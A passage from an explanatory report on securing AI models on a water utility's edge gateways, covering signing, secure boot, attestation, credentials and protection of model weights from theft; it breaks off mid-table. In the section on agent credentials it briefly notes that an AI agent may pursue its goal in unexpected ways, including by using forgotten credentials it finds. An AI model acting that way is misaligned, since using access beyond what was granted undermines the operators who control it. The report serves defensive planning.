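Sigstore suits a developer who publishes models to thousands of strangers. The utility has one signer and 400 devices it controls, so signing with its own key is probably simpler. Doing so also avoids recording every release in a public log. The utility could run a private copy of Sigstore, but that means more servers to maintain. Sigstore is still useful in the office for checking downloads. The ONNX project, for instance, publishes Sigstore records with its Python packages. Staff can verify the publisher's signature, vet the file and then sign it with the utility's key, so the gateways need to trust only one signer.

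### Secure boot and the program that checks

An intruder who can replace the program that checks signatures can make it accept anything. Secure boot protects that program by checking each stage of start-up before it runs. On a well-designed gateway, the chain looks like this:

1. The chip starts with code that the manufacturer built in permanently. The chip also holds a public key, or the hash of one, that nobody can change.
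2. That code checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system.
4. The operating system checks the runtime, the signature-checking program and the public key used for model bundles.
5. The signature-checking program verifies the bundle, and the runtime loads it.

The fourth step matters because some devices check the core of the operating system but not the ordinary files stored beside it. On such a device, an intruder with administrator rights can replace the utility's public key with their own and sign any rule file they choose, without changing the checking program. The public key therefore has to be in the part of the system that secure boot covers.

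On a very small device, such as a battery-powered vibration sensor, the manufacturer often builds the model into the firmware. Secure boot can then check the model and the program with one signature, so the device needs no separate manifest.

Secure boot also has to be on. The utility should ask suppliers to deliver gateways with it already enabled, because turning it on later may require changing the firmware or permanently setting a value in the chip. A mistake in that process can leave a gateway unable to start.

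The chain covers only start-up. An intruder who exploits a bug in a running program may be able to disable the later checks or change the weights in memory. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so it will also pass unless the device blocks a return to older versions. The utility's servers can use attestation to find out what a gateway loaded at start-up, but the gateway needs further protection while it is running.

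### When to check

A gateway that checks a bundle only when downloading it will miss later changes. The files may sit in storage for months, where an intruder, a technician or a failing storage chip can change them. Encrypting the download protects the files only on their way to the gateway. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Mihai Maruseac of Google advises users to sign a model when they train it and "verify it every time you use it". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading.

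"Every time you use it" needs interpretation on a gateway that loads its model once and then runs for eight months. Checking before every prediction would be wasteful. The gateway could check at each start, once a night, and whenever it rereads the rule file. Many programs load a changed settings file without restarting, so checking only at start-up would miss the change to 950 psi until the next restart.

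Even then, if the gateway checks a file and then opens it again to load it, an intruder may be able to swap the file in between. A safer program reads the file into protected memory once, checks that copy and passes the same copy to the runtime.

Repeatedly checking large models takes noticeable time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, took up to 26 seconds on a workstation processor, depending on the type of hash. They argue for checking before every use because insiders can tamper with models too, and cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance. Their system, Sentry, splits the model into blocks and hashes many of them at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Its fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the ordinary processor. Sentry also checks the copy already in the GPU's memory, so it can detect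 changes made between checking and loading.

Gan and Ghodsi tested workstation and data-centre GPUs, not edge devices, but their figures allow a rough estimate. GPT2-XL took up about 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, so 26 seconds works out to about 330 megabytes a second. If a gateway ran at a tenth of that speed, checking a 20-megabyte pump-fault model would take about 0.6 seconds, too little to justify skipping the check. Checking a two-gigabyte language model on a tablet of the same speed would take about a minute. The tablet could run a full check at start-up and overnight, but not each time an engineer opens the app.

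The utility also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If the gateway stops, an attacker can disable the fault detection by corrupting a single byte. The gateway should instead alert the control room and switch to a second, recently approved copy of the bundle. If that copy fails too, a simple pressure switch that doesn't depend on the gateway can still raise an alarm.

Staff should test this with a deliberately altered file, because the checking program may itself be faulty. In version 1.0 of the OMS tool, the command for verifying a model could detect a bad signature and still report success, according to the project's release notes. A script that relied on that report would have loaded the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

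### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has gone further than the other large publishers in signing its models. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. They include DashCamNet, a vision model for dashboard cameras. Customers verify the signature with a certificate from NVIDIA's website, so an offline device needs a copy of the certificate in advance.

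IBM publishes Sigstore signatures for its Granite language models, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing set-ups. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. In April 2025, Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face, the largest source of the models discussed so far, as a future possibility.

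Most publishers do not yet sign their models. According to the description of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a talk at DevConf.CZ that June, developers routinely sign software containers, but AI models "almost never" get signatures. The talk promoted signing tools and its description gives no figures, but the contrast is believable. The utility should therefore expect many downloads to arrive unsigned. It can still sign them itself after vetting, which protects them from then on but does not show whether anyone tampered with them earlier.

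Model signing has had less attention on edge devices than on servers. Sigstore's tool for checking model signatures in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, could suit a larger site with several servers. The OMS program needs Python, which a small controller may not have, so a manufacturer may have to write its own checker. CoSAI lists signing for edge deployment among the areas that need more research.

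### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. Google (2023) conceded early on that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model.

A signature also doesn't show whether the signer's computers were compromised. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders got into the system that built the company's network-management software and added malicious code. The company's own release process then signed the software, and SolarWinds sent it to customers. The attackers didn't need the signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of a leaked one.

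Signing at more than one point can narrow this gap. CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that an insider can't alter it unnoticed in between. But if the training computer is compromised, the first signature will already cover a bad model.

### Guarding the signing key

An intruder who takes over the utility's update server can reach all 400 gateways, but can't make them accept a new rule file without the signing key. This protection works only if the utility keeps the key off the update server, even though storing it there would be more convenient.

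A better place for the private key is a hardware security module, which signs files without ever revealing the key. The OMS program supports such devices. If the module is permanently connected to a computer, though, an intruder who controls that computer can use it to sign anything. The utility releases new bundles perhaps once a month, so it can keep the module in a safe and require two people to unlock it. Before signing, each of them should compare the hash on the screen with the one in the approval record, because otherwise the second person adds little protection.

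The utility can also use two levels of key. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a root key that lasts for years and signs other keys that last for months. The proposal is an expired internet draft, not a standard, but website certificates have long used the same arrangement. The gateways would permanently trust the root key, and staff would take it out of storage only to approve or cancel a signing key. Anyone who stole the root key could forge signing keys and file signatures, so Sharif suggests involving several people each time it is used.

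Sharif also points out that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the type of signature used in the proposal. The OMS program can use the same type. A gateway may stay in service for 15 years, so the utility should buy gateways whose signature-checking software it can replace.

If a thief gets the signing key, the utility should first sign the approved bundle with a new key, then send the new signature and the cancellation of the old key together, in a message signed with the root key. If it cancels the old key first, the signature on the gateways' current bundle becomes invalid, and they may refuse to load it at the next restart even though the bundle is sound. Gateways without a connection will need a visit, starting with the stations where a false reading could do the most harm.

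Staff also need to find out what the thief signed. If the thief used the utility's own key, there may be no record, so staff have to compare the files on the gateways with the approved hashes. Sigstore's public log would list each signature made with a stolen account, which would make the investigation easier. An offline gateway would still accept the thief's bundle, because it checks only that the signature is in the log, not whether the real account holder made it.

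## Giving devices and software their own credentials

Gateway 217 uses signatures to check its files, but the utility's servers also have to verify the gateway's identity. Anyone who holds its credentials can send readings or request updates in its name. The programs on the gateway and the technicians who log in to repair it need credentials too.

### The identities on one gateway

The register lists two credentials for gateway 217, a device certificate and a maintenance account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to audit every AI agent, service account, bot and script, and find out how each one logs in and what it can access. Suppose the utility is also trying out an AI agent on the gateway that reads the logs and drafts repair orders. The audit might then produce this list:

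| Identity | What it needs to do | What it should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| The device | Prove that it is gateway 217 and request credentials for its programs | Change rules or approve updates |
| Inference service | Run the pump-fault model, stop the local pump, send results for station 217 | Change the rule file, report for another station |
| Update client | Download new bundles and store them | Sign bundles, operate the pump |
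| AI agent | Read logs, draft repair orders | Approve an order, change settings |
| Maintenance account | Let a named technician repair the gateway | Work at other stations or after the job ends |

The right-hand column follows from least privilege, the principle that each identity gets only the permissions its job requires. Many of these limits depend on the utility's servers. A thief with gateway 217's credentials can falsify readings for all 400 stations if the servers accept any station's readings from any gateway, but only for station 217 if they accept each station's readings only from its own gateway.

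Separate identities also make the logs more useful. If the update client and the AI agent share an account and a file disappears, nobody can tell from the log which one deleted it. Separ

 identities give limited protection on the gateway itself, because an intruder with administrator rights can usually take over every program there.

### How one password opens a fleet

Some manufacturers give every unit of a product the same password or build the same key into the firmware, so a thief who has one gateway can impersonate them all. Replacing the key is slow because every gateway needs new firmware. Until all of them are updated, the utility must either keep accepting the stolen key or lock out the gateways that still use it.

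The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 show how attackers can exploit default passwords. At the wind and solar farms, CERT Polska found default logins on several kinds of equipment. An account named "Default" let the attackers upload corrupted firmware to controllers made by Hitachi. On another manufacturer's controllers, a default login gave them full administrator rights, which they used to delete files. They also reset the small converters that connect older equipment to the network, then changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable addresses to slow repairs.

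Some of the computers that operators used to view the substations shared a default administrator password, and the attackers wiped data on them. Where the password was different, the attackers tried to break it and failed, and those computers were not wiped. CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers were in each group, but the comparison is useful because the same attackers used the same methods.

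A single default login also let attackers into a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers first got into a cellular router at a wind farm. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. They scanned this network and found a controller at the plant that still had the default password for its "admin" account. From there they spent a week exploring the plant's control network.

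On 29 December the attackers stopped several PLCs and set passwords to keep the operators from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the PLCs and restored the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska had to reconstruct the attack mostly from network logs, because the attackers had wrecked the controller they used to get in.

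A unique password on that controller would have blocked this route, though perhaps not the whole attack. The installer had changed the default password on the wind farm's router, but the attackers still got in, and investigators couldn't determine how. The mobile network made matters worse by letting any device on it connect to any other. The water utility's gateways also use cellular links, so the utility should ask its mobile operator whether the gateways can reach one another and, if so, have that access switched off.

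The problem extends beyond the manufacturers involved in Poland. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* quotes CISA's advice that operators change default passwords immediately and require their suppliers and installers to do the same.

### Passwords and keys in public code

Developers also publish credentials by accident when they write them directly into a program. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. The number of commits (saved changes to code) grew by 43 per cent, so the number of secrets per 1,000 commits fell from about 16 to 15. Leaks of credentials for AI services grew faster, by 81 per cent, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

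According to daily.dev's summary, *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks*, 64 per cent of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been cancelled in 2026. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect leaked secrets, counted secrets in code, not in the firmware of cameras or gateways. But if developers often fail to replace a key in a web service, which they can update in minutes, they are unlikely to do better with a key on 400 gateways.

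### Enrolment, from the factory to the pumping station

Enrolment gives each gateway an identity of its own, so the fleet doesn't need a shared key. A good process relies on a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can create a private key and use it without ever revealing it. The steps are:

1. **The manufacturer gives the gateway a first identity.** The chip creates a key pair, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to the gateway's serial number. IEEE 802.1AR, the standard for device identities, calls this an initial device identifier.
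2. **The utility checks the delivery.** Staff compare the serial number with the purchase order and enter it in the register. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key could otherwise enrol gateways that the utility never bought.
3. **The gateway proves its identity.** The utility's enrolment server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the server verifies the signature. The gateway also checks the server's certificate, so that it doesn't enrol with an impostor.
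4. **The utility gives the gateway a local identity.** The chip creates another key pair, and the utility issues a certificate for "gateway 217". IEEE 802.1AR calls this a locally significant device identifier. The certificate in the register, which expires in June 2027, is one of these.
5. **The programs get short-lived credentials.** The gateway uses its local identity to request a separate credential for the inference service, the update client and the AI agent.

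A battery-powered vibration sensor may be too small or cheap for a TPM. Its manufacturer can instead use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard that derives a key from a secret inside the processor and the hash of the first software the sensor loads. If someone alters that software, the key changes and the sensor can no longer prove its old identity. A genuine update to that software also changes the key, so the utility must then issue a new certificate.

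For the last step, the utility could use SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE, its reference implementation. *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, by Fox, Gilman and colleagues, explains both. Each device runs a SPIRE agent, which is an ordinary background program, not an AI agent. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the agent fetches credentials from a central server, checks which program is asking and gives that program its own credential. The inference service therefore doesn't need a password in a settings file, where an intruder could find it.

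Enrolment is weakest when a device first contacts the server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a setting that lets the device skip checking the server's identity. It is off by default, but an installer who can't get a gateway to connect may be tempted to turn it on. The utility can avoid this by enrolling the gateways in its workshop before sending them to the stations.

Someone who steals a gateway can't copy a key that never leaves its chip, but can make the gateway use that key for as long as the utility's servers accept the gateway. The utility therefore needs to block a gateway as soon as someone notices it is missing, just as it blocks gateways it retires.

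### Attestation

A certificate shows which gateway is asking for a credential. It doesn't show whether an intruder has altered the gateway's software. The register's automatic comparison of hashes has the same weakness, because it relies on the gateway's own report. Attestation makes a false report much harder by having the security chip sign it:

1. **Measure.** As the gateway starts, each stage calculates the hash of the next and passes it to the TPM before running it. The TPM doesn't simply store the hash. It combines the hash with the value it already holds:

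   new value = hash(old value + new measurement)

Here "+" means joining the two pieces of data. Software can add a measurement but can't remove one or choose the final value. The value resets only when the gateway restarts.

2. **Sign.** The utility's server sends a random number. The TPM signs the number together with its current values, so an intruder can't reuse a report from before the break-in.
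3. **Compare.** The server verifies the signature and the random number, then compares the values with those of an approved gateway.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the server issues the short-lived credentials. Otherwise it refuses and alerts the gateway's owner.

If an intruder replaces the program that checks signatures on model bundles, that program's hash changes at the next restart, and so does every later value. Without the TPM's private key, the intruder can't forge a report with the old values, so the gateway gets no new credentials.

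Microsoft recommends checking two things before giving a device anything sensitive. Attestation is used to check whether the runtime and the platform beneath it can be trusted. The components, including the model weights and any agent definitions, are checked through provenance, which is evidence of where each file came from and how it was built.

Checking only the platform or only the files leaves a gap. A gateway with flawless firmware could pass a platform check while running a rule file that sets the alarm at 950 psi. A check of the files alone could approve the right model and rules even if an intruder has changed the operating system to send false readings. The utility can cover much of both by adding the hash of the signed bundle to the start-up measurements and checking where the bundle came from before approving it. Microsoft would also require similar evidence about the computers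 that built each file, which is probably too much for a small utility to collect for every product.

Microsoft treats a released credential as a lease that the gateway must renew with fresh evidence of its state. The gateway loses access if that state no longer matches the approved one. The same check can determine whether the gateway receives the key that decrypts its model.

### How attestation fails

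Like secure boot, this kind of attestation covers only start-up. If an intruder later changes the memory of the running inference service, the TPM will still sign the values recorded at start-up, and the report will not show the change. Restarting the gateway may remove the intruder, but it will not fix the flaw that let them in.

An intruder can also try to hide that a gateway is compromised by having it pass the server's random number to an unaltered gateway and send back that gateway's answer. The utility can prevent this by recording which chip belongs to which gateway and by tying each signed answer to the connection that requested it.

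Physical access gives attackers more options. On many circuit boards, the TPM is a separate chip, and a skilled attacker can interfere with the wires between it and the processor to feed the TPM false measurements. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from some TPMs by timing how long each signature took. Microsoft advises using physical controls against attacks that measurement cannot detect. At a pumping station, these controls might be a locked cabinet and a switch that reports when someone opens the door.

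The most common failures may be administrative. If the fleet has two types of circuit board and three approved firmware versions, the server needs a list of six approved states. If staff forget to add a new state before an update, up to 400 healthy gateways could lose their credentials. Someone under pressure to fix this might approve whatever the gateways are reporting, including any changes an intruder has made. Staff should therefore take the approved values from a clean gateway in the workshop.

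The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls for attestation before credentials are issued only in "higher-assurance environments". It seems right to start with unique passwords and credentials, which cost less. Attestation probably wouldn't have stopped the default logins in Poland, because a controller running genuine software would still have accepted them.

### How long a credential should last

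A short-lived credential limits the damage from theft because it soon expires. In data centres, lifetimes can be very short. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and its agents renew them after 30 minutes, according to the guide *workload identity in a hurry* (2026), which argues that such short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary. An example from hoop.dev, which makes server access software, uses credentials that last five minutes.

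A gateway with a poor cellular link needs more time. If the link fails just before a renewal is due, the gateway has only the rest of the old credential's life:

longest outage it is sure to survive = lifetime − time between renewals

A thief who copies a credential just after a renewal can use it for the full lifetime, unless someone blocks it sooner.

| Lifetime | Renewed every | Outage survived in the worst case | Longest use by a thief |
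|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |

A 24-hour credential renewed at half its life may expire if a storm cuts the link overnight. A seven-day credential renewed at half its life can last through a 3.5-day outage, but a thief could use it for up to a week. Renewing it daily instead lets it last through a six-day outage without giving the thief more time. Three programs on each of 400 gateways would then need 1,200 renewals a day, or less than one a minute on average, which a small server can handle.

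An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential only if the thief can't renew it. Some systems issue a new certificate to anyone who presents a valid old one, so a thief could keep renewing indefinitely. To prevent this, the utility should require proof from the gateway's security chip at every renewal.

The trade-off also depends on where the gateway uses the credential. A credential for the central update server is useless while the link is down, so it can safely expire after 24 hours if the gateway can get another when the link returns. A credential that the inference service uses to operate the pump has to work throughout an outage. It could last 60 days if it is valid only for one pump at one station, because a thief would have to get onto that station's local network to use it.

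The local alarm should keep working even if every credential has expired. For riskier operations, Microsoft advises that a disconnected device wait or repeat its checks if it can't produce acceptable evidence. For example, during a long outage the gateway could keep detecting faults but refuse new logins from the AI agent.

### Coming back after an outage

The gateway's long-lived device certificate should let it request new credentials after a month offline, but the software may not be set up for this. In SPIRE, the agent on the gateway has its own credential, which by default lasts no longer than those it collects for other programs, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. An agent that enrolled with the gateway's TPM can usually enrol again by itself after a long outage, but if it used a join token, a code that works only once, someone has to supply a new one.

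The server's own certificates may also have changed in the meantime. By default, a SPIRE agent that can no longer verify its server won't re-establish trust from scratch. This protects against impostor servers, but it could mean a visit to every station that was offline for too long. The utility can test this by disconnecting a spare gateway for a month and then reconnecting it.

A wrong clock causes trouble here too, as it does when a gateway checks a signed bundle. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a guide to setting up SPIRE on servers with TPMs, puts a correct clock before every other requirement. The certificates in its setup last an hour, so a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that every other machine rejects. A gateway therefore needs a clock that keeps running through a power cut.

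Devices that go offline still need revocation, even when their credentials are short-lived. Seven days is too long to wait for a credential to expire if a thief is sending false readings, so the central servers should also keep a list of blocked gateways. Revocation takes time even in online systems. SPIRL's *Signing Key Rotation*, documentation for a commercial SPIFFE service, explains that when an operator stops trusting a signing key, certificates across the fleet typically renew within minutes. Signed tokens, another type of credential, stay valid for their full lifetime, which is 24 hours by default.

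### Credentials for AI agents

AI agents need their own credentials, just as other software does. In *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that users are sharing their passwords with agents. If an engineer lets the assistant on a tablet use the engineer's login, and the assistant orders 40 pumps by mistake, the log will show that the engineer ordered them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it.

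NIST also objects to long-lived keys and tokens that work for anyone who holds them. A safer token works only with a private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it. Narrow permissions matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent may pursue its goal in unexpected ways, including by using forgotten credentials it finds. The utility should therefore delete old accounts on a gateway before installing an agent there. Asking a person to approve every new request isn't a reliable substitute for narrow permissions, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

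NIST's work on identity standards for software and AI agents is still at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments. It received more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still only planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, however, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens.

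The proposed project covers agents that help office staff, analyse security data or develop software, so it may offer little specific advice for a pumping station. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, but they don't give an answer. For an agent that reads the logs on gateway 217, the utility can reasonably tie the identity to that gateway, because the agent has no reason to run anywhere else.

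## Protecting model weights from theft

A gateway that passes attestation can receive the key that decrypts its model. Encryption takes work to set up, though, and some models contain nothing confidential, so the utility should first consider what a thief would gain from the weights.

### What secrecy is worth

Anyone can download the base version of the tablets' language model from Hugging Face. Only the changes from the contractor's fine-tuning are private, and the main risk with those is that the model will repeat something from the old maintenance notes, such as a door code. Encrypting the weights would not prevent this, because anyone who picked up an unlocked tablet could still ask the model for the code. The contractor should delete such details before training.

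The theft of a privately trained model can do more harm. A competitor can use it without paying for the data and the training. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of Android apps, estimated that one leaked model could cost the companies involved up to millions of dollars. The weights also help an attacker find inputs that fool the model and test whether a particular record was in the training data. The latter is serious for a model trained on medical records but hardly matters for one trained on pump vibrations.

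Keeping a model's weights secret gives less protection against inputs designed to fool it if the developer started from a public model. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) successfully attacked all 10 Android apps they targeted by finding public models that closely resembled the apps' own. Encryption would have made the closest match harder to identify, but an attacker could still try the most popular public models one by one.

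The defence papers reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues concentrated on theft, and none covered adversarial attacks. An organisation that took its priorities from these papers could spend its whole budget on preventing theft and still have a camera that a printed pattern can fool. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on misleading inputs. A survey cited in the review describes this as workable even on very small devices.

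A rough calculation helps set a limit on spending. Suppose the utility thinks that sabotage using stolen weights would cost $500,000, and that encryption would cut the chance of sabotage from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent over the gateways' lifetime. Encryption is then worth $2,000, or $5 per gateway. That would justify switching on a feature the gateways already have, but not buying 400 new ones. The percentages are guesses, but the calculation makes it easier to compare encryption with other uses of the money, such as a second pressure sensor.

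### Where a thief can get the weights

A model is easiest to copy from storage. A thief can remove the storage chip from a gateway, but may not need physical access to the device. Anyone can download an Android app, unpack it and look for model files. Some manufacturers also publish their firmware for download, with the model inside.

If the file is encrypted, the thief can wait until the device decrypts it and then copy the model from memory. Sun and colleagues built a tool that does this on the researcher's own phone. It copies large blocks of memory just before an app releases them, because by then the app has decrypted and loaded the whole model. The tool then checks each block for words that model files usually contain, such as layer names. It recovered some models that their owners had encrypted several times.

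Side-channel attacks, which measure signals such as timing and power use, are a third route. They often reveal a model's structure and sometimes let an attacker estimate its weights. The connection between a processor and a separate accelerator can reveal even more. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review that also tested published attacks and defences, describes an attack that recovered an entire model from unencrypted traffic to a graphics card.

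These attacks are harder to carry out than the papers about them may suggest. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of one tool that infers a model's structure from memory activity, but the tool failed on models from real apps. They could not run another tool on such models because it supported only four outdated hardware designs.

A thief can also copy a model's behaviour without taking its weights, by feeding it thousands of inputs and training a new model on the answers. Nayan and colleagues doubt that this is practical on small devices, since 10,000 queries would noticeably increase power use and the owner might stop them. But the owner can't monitor a gateway that has been stolen. Defences that hide the weights don't prevent this kind of copying, because the model has to give answers to be useful.

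### How often extraction has worked

The best evidence comes from two large studies of Android apps.

| | Sun and colleagues (2020) | Nayan and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Apps searched | 46,753 | About 210,000 |
| What they found | 1,468 apps with models on the device | About 16,500 models, some 3,000 of them different |
| Unprotected in storage | 41% of those apps | 48.81% of all models, 33.83% of the different ones |
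| Taken from memory | 18 models, used in 347 apps | None of the 10 tried |

The later study found 16,500 models, of which slightly fewer than half were readable, though it is sometimes summarized as having recovered them all. The roughly 8,050 readable files contained only about 1,000 different models, so each readable model appeared about eight times on average, compared with about four times for the protected ones. The most widely copied models therefore seem to be the least protected, perhaps because many were already public.

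One of the 41 and 49 per cent figures counts apps and the other counts models, so the difference between them does not show that protection got worse. Nayan and colleagues found, however, that the readable share in their own collection rose between 2020 and 2023. The safer conclusion is that several years of warnings produced no clear improvement.

Results for encrypted models are less consistent. Sun and colleagues' abstract reports that they extracted models from 66 per cent of the protected apps, but their detailed count of 347 apps is only about two-fifths. Nayan and colleagues used the same tool on 10 encrypted models and got no complete, usable copy. The tool failed on some apps, while others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the same approach failed on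 nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial for their own tool.

Encryption therefore makes large-scale theft harder. But a thief who wants one particular model is better placed than these researchers, because opening a bank account is a small obstacle if the model is valuable enough. The studies cover phones, and there is no comparable count for cameras or industrial gateways.

### Encryption with a key tied to the device

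Sun and colleagues found apps that came with the key or licence needed to unlock their own models. The utility can avoid this mistake by using the security chip in each gateway:

1. The utility encrypts the pump-fault model with a random key, the model key. All 400 gateways can use the same encrypted file.
2. It encrypts the model key separately for each gateway, so that only that gateway's chip can unlock it.
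3. The gateway stores the encrypted model next to its own encrypted copy of the key.
4. At start-up, the chip unlocks the model key if the gateway is running approved software.
5. The runtime decrypts the weights into memory.

A thief who removes the storage chip, finds an old backup or intercepts an update gets two files that are useless without the security chip.

Unlike unique credentials, this arrangement does not limit the damage to one gateway, because every gateway runs the same model. A thief who copies the decrypted weights from station 217 has the model for the whole fleet. Separate keys still help because they keep each stored copy encrypted, but the model is only as safe as the least protected gateway. Using a new model key for each version at least prevents someone who has stolen one key from decrypting the next release.

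Decrypting model weights takes little time. In Nayan and colleagues' test, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds, so a 20-megabyte pump-fault model might take 0.4 seconds at start-up. Faster software and hardware make decryption practical even for large models. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) decrypted an eight-gigabyte language model in 0.9 seconds on a small development board.

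The more likely problem is that a gateway loses access to its own model. If its security chip fails, or an update changes the approved software without anyone preparing the chip for it, the gateway cannot decrypt an intact model. The utility should keep its own copy of the model and every model key in a safe place, and test each update on a spare gateway first. The local pressure alarm should not depend on the encrypted file.

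### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand without encrypting it. A developer can rename the layers, remove all descriptive text or turn the model into program code. This slows down anyone who wants to study the model, but as Sun and colleagues point out, a thief can use an obfuscated model without understanding it.

Some developers go further and use a compiler to turn the model into machine code for a particular processor. This scatters the weights and operations through a program, leaving no separate model file to copy. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reverses the compilation. It uses a language model to recognise what each part of the program does, then runs the program and monitors its memory to recover the weights. In tests on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models, the tool rebuilt nearly identical models from the 88 that had not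 been quantised. Its copies of the eight quantised ones were less exact, with an average accuracy of 72 per cent when only the model's first answer counted.

The weaker result is more relevant to a gateway because edge models are usually quantised, though eight programs are a small sample. Language models have improved greatly since 2025 and can now do much of the tedious work that made obfuscation effective, so relying on obfuscation would be unwise for a device with a 15-year service life.

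Restrictions in a file format are no safer. Google designed TensorFlow Lite models, which are common in phone apps, to be read-only after conversion, but *THEMIS* used the format's published description to rebuild writable versions.

Obfuscation slows a model only slightly, but it can also make the model harder for the customer to inspect. For example, a utility that buys cameras with a disguised model will have more trouble examining it, whether it uses scanners or specialists. A buyer should not treat obfuscation as a reason to pay more.

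### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects weights while the model is running. It is a part of the processor that isolates its code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Phones and many edge devices have a version called Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for ordinary software and a secure world for protected programs. Programs in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory, so an intruder with administrator rights on the gateway cannot simply copy the weights.

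A flaw in the secure world's software could still let the intruder in. TrustZone does not encrypt the memory chips, so a skilled thief who has the device may be able to read them directly. Side-channel attacks also remain possible. An intruder who controls the normal world can also change the sensor readings before they reach the model, or the model's answers afterwards, so the control room could receive false reports about the pump even if the TEE kept the pump-fault model secret.

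Speed is the main obstacle to running large models in the secure world. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on a development board with 16 gigabytes of memory. Processing a short prompt took 30.06 seconds in the secure world and 1.94 seconds in the normal world. The secure world was slower because it had only the ordinary processor, while the normal world could use the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for AI calculations. Manufacturers usually leave the NPU in the normal world because switching it between the two worlds is complicated.

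Memory is the other problem, because TrustZone can protect only a few regions, and each has to be a single unbroken block. On a busy device, free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system has to move other programs' data to make room. Setting aside eight gigabytes took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

The device could reserve the block of memory permanently, but then other programs can't use it. When Wu and colleagues did this, a PostgreSQL database on the same board slowed by 43 per cent, from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. Releasing the memory after each request avoided the slowdown, but users then waited about two and a half times as long for the first word of an answer.

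These figures come from a model hundreds of times larger than the pump-fault model. At 20 megabytes, the pump-fault model would fit into a TEE much more easily, and the gateway may not need an NPU to run it. The utility's larger cost would probably be the engineering work of adapting the runtime to work inside the TEE and maintaining that version for as long as the gateways are in use. *THEMIS* cites the difficulty of supporting models from many developers as one reason few phone apps use TEEs for this purpose.

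### How TZ-LLM and FlexServe cut the cost

Two systems from Shanghai Jiao Tong University make TEEs much more practical for language models.

A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so while the device calculates with one set, TZ-LLM can prepare memory for the next set, load those weights from storage and decrypt them. This overlap removes much of the delay. If there is memory to spare after a request, the system keeps the weights that the next request will need first.

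Wang and colleagues' design also gives the secure world access to the NPU. The NPU's software has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, and moving all of it into the TEE would add many possible flaws. The design puts only about 1,000 lines there, which start and check protected jobs. The rest stays in the normal world and handles tasks such as scheduling and power management.

FlexServe does not need an unbroken block of memory. A small monitoring program protects a piece of memory by removing it from a table that determines what the normal operating system can reach. The operating system still manages the protected memory and can request its return when other apps need it, but cannot read the contents. Preparing eight gigabytes took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44, and switching the NPU to protected use took 0.21 milliseconds.

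| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
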